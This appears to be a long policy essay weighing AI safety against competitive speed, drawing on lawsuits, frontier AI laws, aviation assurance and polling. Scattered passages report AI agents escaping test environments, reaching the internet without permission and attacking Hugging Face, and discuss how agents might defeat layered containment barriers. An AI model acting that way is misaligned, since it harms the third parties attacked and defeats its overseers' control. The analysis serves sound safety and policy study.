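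The European Union dropped a proposed law on AI liability in early 2025, but its revised product liability rules expressly count software, including AI, as a product. The rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, injury and some damage to property or data, but a company can't use the rules to recover its own business losses if an AI agent breaks into its servers.

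### State lawsuits and the federal inquiry

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled the public about ChatGPT's safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June. Iowa's suit includes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, and several suits cite the Hugging Face attack. Private plaintiffs filed five more suits within a day of the states' suits, including one that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed over the death of a 15-year-old.

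The states accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next without enough safety testing, so these cases bear directly on competition. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reported that they also accuse the company of undermining safety in the pursuit of profit. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It introduced a version for teenagers in August, two months after Florida sued. Legal pressure may have contributed to the change, but OpenAI could have been planning it anyway. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, later said that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

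Legal penalties for unsafe AI products could be large. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over social media's effects on teenagers, and added stronger protections to Facebook and Instagram. But the settlement came nearly three years after dozens of states sued. An AI developer can release several generations of models in that time, so the managers who cut a test short may have moved to another company before the developer faces any penalty.

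Besides money, the states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Such an order would limit the speed of capability development, not just release, but it would bind only one company. A state judge would also have to decide what counts as showing alignment, when researchers have no reliable way to show it for the most capable systems.

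The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, is also investigating. In October, Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had demanded records from OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC confirmed this, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also intends to question senior executives under oath.

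OpenAI's and Anthropic's investigations of the summer's incidents explained how agents got out, but not whether competition had led managers to rush. The FTC can compel people to answer that question, although it might not ask it or might not publish the answers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. Such liability would cover harm to bystanders before a product exists.

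The law against deception mainly punishes a company for saying one thing and doing another, so a company can protect itself by saying less. One of the states' complaints is that OpenAI didn't fulfil a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. A rival that had never made such a pledge would be harder to sue, even if it spent less on safety. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, argues that public commitments allow the FTC to punish companies that break them. That is probably right, but the threat of punishment also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep those commitments vague.

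### Laws for frontier developers

Laws written for frontier AI can require precautions before anyone gets hurt. The table compares the main ones with the White House Accord, which is not a law.

| Rule | Applies to | Main requirements | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models offered in the EU, with extra duties for those posing "systemic risk" | Documentation and a copyright policy; extra duties to test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect models from theft | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
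| California's frontier AI law | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models and serious incidents | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
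| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | First deadline 31 December 2026 | None |

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Kierans and colleagues stress that this test covers what a model might be able to do as well as how a customer uses it. That suits frontier models, which can be dangerous before anyone has chosen a commercial use for them. Developers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

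California's law also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. Both provisions could reveal problems that customers would never see. Illinois has gone further by requiring audits, whereas California and New York rely mostly on what developers report about themselves.

None of these laws limits the speed of capability research. The EU comes closest to being able to stop a release, since the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The American state laws mostly require a company to describe its precautions and then follow its own description, so they set a minimum standard for openness rather than for safety. A developer with weak precautions can comply as long as it is honest about them, and adopting stricter ones gives it more commitments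 it could break.

The fines are also small compared with what a company might earn by hurrying. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would take about 11 days of its revenue, but a company might still be willing to pay that if it believed that launching a month early would win it customers for years. An order to withdraw the model, or the publicity and lawsuits that follow a fine, would probably be a stronger deterrent.

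### What the White House Accord adds

The White House Accord covers some of what the state laws leave out. Its signatories agreed to monitor whether their models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and whether the models break into systems without permission. These controls apply during training as well as after release. An internal team would check that the controls work, an outside auditor would check them independently, and a committee of the board would make sure the company fixes any problems.

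The Accord was still mostly a plan in December 2026. On 3 December the companies met officials and agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and said they aimed to have their board committees meet by then. Hiring auditors before the standards are due seems a little odd, but experienced auditors might help the companies write better ones.

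President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". It has no penalties or federal supervision, and it doesn't specify what auditors must test or who may do the auditing, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. This could create a race among auditors like the one the agreement is meant to restrain among developers. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor warns that without rules, auditors who do the work properly may lose business to those who don't. Stricter rules would suit a reputable auditing firm, but the danger is real because companies pay for their own audits.

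The Accord may still gain some legal force through the courts. The law firm Arnold & Porter writes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. Kierans and colleagues make the same argument about voluntary technical standards. A victim's lawyer could ask why a developer had no outside auditor when six of the industry's largest companies had agreed they needed one. Under the tugboat case, signing wouldn't be a complete defence, since a court could decide that the whole industry should have done more.

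In Gan's model, the Accord increases safety effort without slowing the race. The signatories also state that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

### Would a common rule remove the penalty for care?

A rule that applies to every developer could protect a careful one from being overtaken. An opinion piece in Financial Express gives the example of OpenAI deciding that a model needs six more months of testing. If Anthropic and Google have to do the same tests, OpenAI doesn't fall behind by doing them. The technical tradeoff remains, since each company still spends time and money on testing, but much of the competitive tradeoff goes away.

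To stop companies from gaining an advantage by taking less care, a rule has to set the level of care required, or at least a minimum. If it only tells each company to follow its own policy, the company with the weakest policy keeps its advantage. Regulators also have to enforce the rule evenly against every serious competitor, including those abroad. Companies will still compete to pass the required tests as quickly as possible. That can be useful if they invent better tests, but harmful if they train their models to score well without making them safer.

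Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* quotes Aidan Gomez, the founder of Cohere, a smaller AI developer, as asking whether a few "market-dominant AI companies from Silicon Valley" should set safety standards for the whole world. As a competitor, he would benefit from keeping them out of that role. But the Accord strengthens his objection, because its six signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and courts might later apply those standards to companies that didn't take part.

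Compliance can also cost small companies far more relative to their size. A $20 million set of audits takes 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 20% at one that earns $100 million. California's revenue threshold largely avoids this by reserving most duties for big companies. But a small company with enough computing power could then build a dangerous model and escape most of those duties. A government could avoid both problems by applying the rule to every frontier model and paying for small developers' tests.

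No law stops an AI company from pausing alone, and both OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2026, though their pauses lasted weeks and covered only part of their work. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says that labs that want to slow down can do so without asking anyone, and he sees their requests for government action as requests for protection from competition. But in Gan's model, one lab that slows down alone reduces the risk far less than a common rule would, so a careful company has a reason to want such a rule even though it can pause alone.

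Whether Sacks's suspicion is justified depends on what the rule says. If every frontier model must pass certain tests, a newcomer can still overtake the leader by building a better model that passes them, whereas a limit on how fast anyone may advance tends to preserve the companies' current ranking. Financial Express therefore argues that regulation should set safety conditions and leave the pace to companies. That would be better for competition, but it would do less to restrain a race if capability keeps growing faster than researchers' ability to test it. Amodei proposes both kinds of rule, so the objection applies mainly to the limit on pace.

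### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree on the common rule among themselves. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow development and so made the subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis each publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them.

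The plaintiffs object to companies slowing down together, which they call a "shortcut", but not to a company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They also don't oppose companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer says that AI could kill everyone if companies control safety through self-serving private agreements.

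The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that there was an agreement. Executives who praise the same essay haven't necessarily promised one another anything, and the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced that summer show no sign of coordination. But the case was still going in November, when a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from it, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The ruling was procedural and did not find that anyone had broken the law.

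A real agreement to slow down would be at more legal risk, even with good motives. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures, but the court held that companies can't defend such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Frontier developers that defended an agreement to limit their speed by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They would have a better chance of defending an agreement to share test methods or warn one another about incidents, because such an agreement needn't limit what any of them sells.

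The possible damages could deter a company from agreeing to a joint pause even if it expects to win in court. Successful plaintiffs in such cases can claim three times their losses. Suppose 50 million people pay $20 a month for subscriptions, or $12 billion a year in total, and a year's slowdown makes those subscriptions 5% less valuable. Their losses would be $600 million, and the companies could owe $1.8 billion.

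Amodei anticipated this problem and asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Both can be right, because a company can invite outside evaluators without an agreement with its rivals, but a shared limit on training requires one.

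The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't plan to challenge an arrangement, but that doesn't stop their customers from suing. The president's signature on the Accord doesn't exempt them either. Congress could pass an exemption, or it could set the limit itself so that companies wouldn't need to agree with one another. A law would also answer part of Gomez's objection, because elected representatives would write the rule. But days after Amodei's essay, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", which made a federal limit on speed unlikely soon.

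## How other engineering fields treat safety

Aircraft makers, bridge builders and car companies also face rivals, deadlines and impatient investors, but none of them advertises a product as cheaper because it skipped safety tests. This comparison accounts for much of the appeal of the view that safety is a baseline requirement. Huang used chip design as his example, but aviation is a better test because its failures kill people and its engineers have worked out in detail how much evidence of safety is enough.

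### How an aircraft system gets approved

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe how engineers establish the safety of critical systems such as aircraft flight control. The two have worked on critical software for decades and were among the first to propose structured safety cases. They list eight steps, which for an autopilot come down to roughly these five:

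1. Engineers describe the aircraft, its sensors, the weather and the crew, and then specify what the autopilot must do, such as keeping the altitude within a certain range.
2. They look for hazards, meaning circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command. A remedy can bring its own hazards. If they add a system to put out fires, they have to consider what happens when it fails.
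3. They design the aircraft to tolerate faults. In a civil aircraft, no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
4. They gather evidence that the design removes or reduces every hazard, and that the software does what the design requires. The worse the possible failure, the stronger the evidence must be.
5. They put the whole argument into an assurance case, a broader version of a safety case, which people independent of the project can challenge before anyone decides whether the aircraft may fly.

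The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software by itself, because the same program can be harmless in one aircraft and deadly in another. This problem is extreme for AI models. A model that is safe as a chatbot may be dangerous once a customer gives it access to a hospital's computers.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements, even though engineers check it mostly with code reviews, automated analysis and testing. Software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, when engineers overlook a hazard or make a wrong assumption about a sensor or a pilot. Deciding what counts as safe is the hardest part, and a company can't do it in the last week before a launch.

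### How many tests a safety claim needs

The rules for commercial aircraft require that no catastrophic failure be expected during the combined operating life of all aircraft of one type. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate the failure rate this allows. A modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the tolerated rate is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight.

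Nobody can establish such a rate by testing alone. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, so testers need about that many failure-free trials to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *p*. The last column of the table shows how long those trials would take with 1,000 AI agents working round the clock on one-hour tasks.

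| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures | Time with 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340 years |

If engineers fix a fault after a failed test, they have a different system and, strictly speaking, should restart the count. A developer that retrains its model every month can therefore never collect enough trials for the bottom row, and would struggle to collect enough for the row above it. OpenAI reported that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in the company's test of that behaviour. A thousand runs of such a test without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 1,000.

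At a failure rate of one in a million, a service that handled a billion requests a day would still fail 1,000 times a day. Trials to measure such a rate must resemble real use, and someone must be able to tell success from failure every time. Both conditions are hard to meet for an agent that customers can use for almost any task.

Aircraft engineers can justify long periods of flying from much shorter tests because they understand what they have built. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours is about 50–50. By the same reasoning, its chance of running for another 10*n* hours is only 1 in 11. But if engineers are already 95% sure, from studying the design, that it contains no dangerous faults, that chance rises to at least 96%. So 10,000 hours of testing can justify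 100,000 hours of flying, which may be enough for the first year of service. If nothing fails that year, the record justifies more flying hours in the second.

### Whether AI developers could do the same

AI developers don't have this prior confidence. A model learns its behaviour from examples, and even the people who trained it can't explain in detail why it does what it does. It also has no fixed purpose, which makes it hard to specify the conditions it must handle. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers have to fall back on methods such as random testing and red-teaming, which "deliver very low confidence".

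Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued in 2021 that established safety practices would be enough. He said people worried about extinction had rejected those practices wholesale, and called this one of the dumbest mistakes that very smart people had ever made. The next year he urged researchers to write a proper specification, with hundreds of pages on how a system should behave in each area of use and how much error to accept. When companies are racing, writing these limits down early would make it harder for managers to redefine failure close to a launch date.

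Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He had worked as a physicist at an engineering firm that built missile guidance systems and an instrument that had to survive inside the sun's corona. His colleagues could say exactly what each part was supposed to do. Byrnes asks what the specification would be for an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody in 1994 could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because the business didn't exist yet. An AGI would be valuable because it could invent such things.

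Byrnes thinks that specifying only what the system must not do also fails. A clever AI that follows the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it follows their spirit, one line telling it not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages, and nobody knows how to make a system follow either reliably.

This reply is strong for rules that the AI has to interpret, but much weaker for limits that something else enforces. "No connection to the internet" is a good specification, and a properly built network can enforce it however the model behaves. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of design, in which the AI is treated as an untrusted part and surrounded with simpler guards that engineers understand. Their *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) urges developers to engineer systems that use AI safely instead of trying to build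 safe AI. In 2024 they compared relying on adjustments to the model itself to leaving a fox in charge of a henhouse, and found no mention of guards or layered defences in the company and government safety policies they had examined.

Containment is the part of AI safety that best fits the comparison with aviation. OpenAI's containment failed in September 2026, when a single configuration error was enough to give a research model some access to the internet. That design would have violated a rule that no single fault may cause a serious failure.

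Unlike aircraft parts, AI agents sometimes look for ways to defeat other parts of the system. Suppose a developer puts two barriers around an agent, and each stops 999 escape attempts in 1,000. If the barriers fail independently, one attempt in a million gets through both. But if an agent that beats the first barrier has learned enough to have a 50% chance of beating the second, one attempt in 2,000 gets through. Barriers also become harder to build as agents do more open-ended work. A simple program can block a network connection, but it can't determine whether a business plan is fraudulent, so the barrier may have to be another AI system with similar weaknesses.

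Byrnes still thinks engineering practice matters for AI developers. His colleagues' instrument had to work the first time it reached the sun, and he expects powerful AI will also have to behave well the first time it has a real chance to seize control. He regards deep understanding, and tests that check it, as the bare minimum for that. Gradual progress doesn't reassure him because, he writes, if a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, trying one a tenth of the size first doesn't help.

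One commenter thought Byrnes was asking too much, and that making a model 99.99% reliable at narrow tasks would still be a big part of the solution. Byrnes answered that a car tested on a warm, dry indoor track may fail in cold rain. Who is right depends on how far real use will differ from the tests. The gap may be small for a customer service agent, so Achiam's approach looks sensible there, but Byrnes is more convincing about an agent that designs its own successor.

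His argument also makes Huang's slogan more demanding than it sounds. If safety is an engineering problem as aircraft engineers would understand it, a developer that can't explain why its most dangerous system is safe hasn't finished the job. Byrnes says AI companies lack the ability, culture and time to do such work, and generally don't want to.

### Familiar words with weaker meanings

AI developers use many of the terms of safety engineering. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025), Khlaaf and Myers West accuse them of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the terms while dropping the standards behind them. The paper is mainly about military AI, and both writers work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry.

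Their best example is the safety case, which companies in other industries use to show that a system meets a target set by someone else. They object that Google DeepMind's policy described setting the target on the basis of the safety case, which lets the company decide how safe its system must be. The meaning of red-teaming has also changed. In cybersecurity, it is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful answers, often without saying where the model will be used or how often it may fail.

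Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the study of risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. He proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. Although the figure is debatable, an inspector can use it to check whether a company complies. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk doesn't include a number that an inspector could use this way.

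Some industries also grade safeguards by how often they fail when needed. At the lowest of four levels, a safeguard may fail 1% to 10% of the time, and at the highest, 0.001% to 0.01%. Anthropic's first commercially usable classifiers let through less than 5% of jailbreaks, which would put them at the lowest level. The comparison is rough and somewhat unfair, because the test attacks were designed to be difficult. Still, the result counted as a major advance for an AI safeguard, while a chemical plant might need a safeguard hundreds of times more reliable.

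Later events weakened part of Khlaaf and Myers West's critique. They had dismissed worries about AI systems acting on their own as speculative and unsupported by evidence, but a year later, agents at two companies had broken out of their test environments. Developers were right to study that danger, and traditional safety engineering had no ready-made method for doing so. But Khlaaf and Myers West were right that nobody outside the companies had decided how much of this risk was acceptable.

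### Software teams that are both fast and reliable

Evidence that speed and safety can rise together comes mainly from ordinary software. DORA, a research programme now part of Google Cloud, has surveyed software professionals for more than a decade. Many companies once updated their software about once a year, in large, risky batches. DORA's early surveys found that teams that released small changes far more often had fewer failures. *DORA 2025 faster but are we any better* (2025) reports that the best teams could release hundreds of times a day with lower failure rates than their peers.

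A small change is easier to test than a large one, and if it breaks something, the team knows where to look and can quickly undo it. Teams that release often also have to automate their tests, and those tests then check every later release for mistakes.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) calls the tradeoff between speed and stability "a myth". DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025 and also drew on more than 100 hours of interviews and other qualitative material. It measured speed by how often a team releases changes, how long a change takes to reach users and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release. It measured instability by how many releases need immediate repair and how many are unplanned fixes. It sorted the answers into seven types of team, and two of these, which together made up 40% of respondents, did well on both speed and stability.

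The survey shows that some teams are both fast and stable, probably because they have better engineers, tools and managers. It doesn't show that a given team could speed up without breaking more things, or that a good team under pressure wouldn't benefit from slowing down. Another 15% of respondents worked in teams with stable systems that did high-quality work at a slower pace. Respondents also described their own teams at a single point in time, so their answers can't establish cause and effect.

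The results on AI tools fit less well with the claim that the tradeoff is a myth. In 2024 DORA estimated that when a team's use of AI rose by 25%, instability rose by 7.2% and work delivered fell by 1.5%. By 2025 heavier AI use was associated with more work delivered, but still with more instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, wasn't surprised. He told TechTarget (2025) that there is always pressure to move faster and that "stability kind of comes second". *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) describes AI as amplifying whatever a team already does well or badly.

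More recent figures show a similar pattern, though they come from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams. The company studied about 22,000 developers over two years. Entrepreneur's *AI Is Accelerating Software Development* reports that the chance of an incident per change more than tripled, and that changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Anthropic had a similar problem when it created training environments faster than it could vet them. In each case, people sped up the work that AI made easy before they sped up the checking.

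### Building quality in

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming made a related argument about factories. In 1950 he told Japanese executives that they couldn't fix poor products by adding inspectors at the end of the line, and he later advised managers to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality". Inspectors find some defective products after the factory has paid to make them. Improving the process prevents defects and saves the cost of scrapping or repairing them, so a factory can become faster and better at once. Deming's argument is the best support for the charitable reading of Huang's "false choice".

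*You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, a post on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, applies Deming's point to AI. On this view, red-teaming and output filters are forms of inspection, and the defects they look for arise in training. The author is promoting a product that supposedly prevents such defects, so his claim that the dominant approach has reached its limits deserves some suspicion. Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed training environments is better evidence, because it suggests that repairing such environments prevents some failures that a later test might miss.

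A factory manager can see a cracked weld and trace it to a machine, but an AI developer may not know that a model has a defect, let alone which part of training caused it. Aviation still combines careful design with a great deal of inspection, and a developer that understands its product less well needs more of both.

### Mistakes that a company can undo

The software findings apply to failures that people can reverse. Suppose a team makes 1,000 releases a year and 1% of them fail. If it can undo each failure in an hour, it loses ten hours a year, which is a small loss in exchange for moving quickly. Now suppose one failure in a hundred does permanent harm. The team should expect one such failure every ten years. If it releases ten times as often with the same failure rate, it should expect one every year.

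Frontier developers face both kinds. OpenAI can withdraw an update that makes ChatGPT too flattering, but it can't undo harm the update has done to a user. It can't take back open model weights that people have downloaded, and Hugging Face can't make its four stolen code repositories secret again. Bloomfield and Rushby accept learning by doing where some failures are tolerable, but not for systems too important to fail. For those, they would use the same monitoring to catch near misses early enough to prevent a disaster.

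They also tentatively suggest that a risk to humanity's existence might call for a failure rate about a thousand times lower than the one for aircraft. They consider such risks remote, so they aren't trying to support Amodei's case. But no amount of rapid release could show that a system meets that standard, because the developer would have to survive the failures it was learning from.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

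Aviation's standards have also slipped under commercial pressure. When Boeing updated its 737 to compete with a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus, it fitted larger engines further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically and took its readings from one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings led MCAS to push the noses of two aircraft down until they crashed, killing 346 people. Bloomfield and Rushby call the crashes an egregious example of a requirements failure, because Boeing hadn't dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

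After an 18-month investigation, a US House committee reported in September 2020 that competition with Airbus had put Boeing under heavy pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule. Boeing had promised one airline $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the new model, so it had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and an international panel of regulators had already found signs of undue pressure on some of them.

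After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there might be about 15 more over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Regulators grounded the fleet only after a second crash, less than five months after the first. The grounding lasted about 20 months in the United States.

The disaster cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, far more than a second sensor input and proper training would have. The company had a strong financial reason to be careful, as Huang and Zuckerberg would expect. But the launch date and the discount were certain, while a crash was only a possibility that managers could persuade themselves to ignore. This happened in an industry with a numerical safety target and decades of experience, so it can surely happen in AI development, where companies write their own rules.

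### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are closer to frontier AI because they rely on learned models and come from companies with impatient investors. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks companies should stop saying safety comes first. In *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*, he points out that no chief executive would bankrupt a company to make its cars slightly safer, and few passengers would pay $1,000 for a slightly safer version of a $20 ride.

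Koopman would replace the slogan with a minimum set of requirements that a company meets "no matter what". These should protect pedestrians, other drivers and emergency services as well as passengers, and the company should publish how well it meets them. Beyond that minimum, it may reasonably weigh extra safety against profit. This is nearly the same idea as Huang's baseline requirement, but Koopman is much less confident that companies will keep to it. He writes that a company's survival inevitably ranks above its internal safety goals, and that the penalty for cutting corners may not come until after the next round of funding.

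In June 2023, the website of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, said that "Safety never takes a backseat". A few months later, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her under a Cruise taxi, which dragged her for several yards. The slogan had no power to restrain Cruise, but the state did, and it withdrew the company's permission to operate driverless cars there. Bloomfield and Rushby note that Cruise's poor initial response to the accident probably contributed to this penalty.

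The public may also demand more safety than engineers expect. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, said that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. A company that set its own target might well have been pleased with a tenfold reduction in deaths.

### Where the requirement held

Aviation's requirement has usually held because companies can't decide alone whether they have met it. The standard is set before a project starts, and a regulator can refuse approval or ground a fleet. Every manufacturer selling in the same market faces the same rule. During the 737 MAX's certification, the rule against single faults remained in force, but the FAA left too much of the judgement about compliance to Boeing employees.

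Fast software teams manage without a regulator because their own failures affect them within minutes. This quick feedback does little to prevent rare failures that hurt other people.

Both approaches involve trade-offs. One commenter on Byrnes's essay, who had worked on large computer systems, said that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further improvement takes far more money than the last and sacrifices far more features and speed in making changes. Aircraft makers accept similar sacrifices partly because their competitors have to make them too. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that good assurance supports innovation by catching problems early, and that may be right over the life of a product. But a company has to pay for assurance before the benefits arrive, and that is when it is most tempted to chase a close rival.

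Airlines and manufacturers also have to report incidents in which nobody was hurt, and the FAA can order changes to every aircraft of the type involved. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to report that agents reached the internet without permission during its tests in late May. Investigators outside the company could have asked about it six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic might have checked its own test environments in June instead of July.

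## What the public and AI workers prefer, and what the debate leaves out

Aviation has strict safety rules partly because the public won't tolerate many crashes. Polls suggest that most Americans want strict rules for AI too, and would accept slower progress to get them. It is less clear what they mean by slower progress, or how much they would give up for it.

### Whether AI is moving too fast

The polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei's essay. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more worried about the pace than Republicans (76% against 54%). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) adds that 27% thought the pace was about right.

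The summer's events don't seem to have changed many minds. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% in February, months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. The comparison between Pew and AP-NORC is rough, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked a side.

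"Too fast" can also mean many things. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A developer could test its next model for six more months without making Theusch's job any safer.

### Choosing between speed and care

Some pollsters have asked people to choose between speed and care. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and Vigers and Lall's Gallup report, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, cover two such questions from 2025. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covers a third, from December 2025, and Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) covers a similar one. The last row of the table comes from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). The institute campaigns for caution and recruited its respondents from opt-in online panels.

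| Poll | Who answered | Careful option | Faster option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, May 2025 | Americans | Create AI slowly and get it right first time, even if that delays breakthroughs: 77% | Develop it quickly to speed breakthroughs, even with mistakes: 23% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | US adults | Keep rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly: 80% | Develop it as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules: 9% |
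| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop it carefully to manage risks: about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |
| Balara, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Put protecting the public first: 80% | Put promoting innovation first: 19% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Review advanced models for serious risks before release: 69% | Avoid new reviews and help companies develop AI quickly: 19% |

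The majorities are large, but the questions make caution easy to choose. Respondents had to answer without knowing whether the delay would last a month or ten years. The Axios question also includes mistakes in the faster option, which few people would want.

Support for a policy can depend greatly on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute asked the same voters twice about a temporary ban on building more powerful AI until research proved such systems safe. The ban drew 63% support when the only alternative was no regulation, but 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety measures, which 66% chose.

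The safety measures resemble a baseline requirement, while the ban is an extreme limit on the speed of capability development. When offered both, most voters prefer the kind of standard Huang describes, although they want it to be law and he doesn't. The institute didn't offer them an option like Amodei's pacing, which is somewhere between the two.

This seems to conflict with another result from the same survey, in which 82% agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. That policy is similar to the ban that 21% chose. People often agree with a sensible-sounding statement when they aren't offered an alternative, so the 82% figure probably overstates how many would choose to stop.

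### What happens when pollsters mention China

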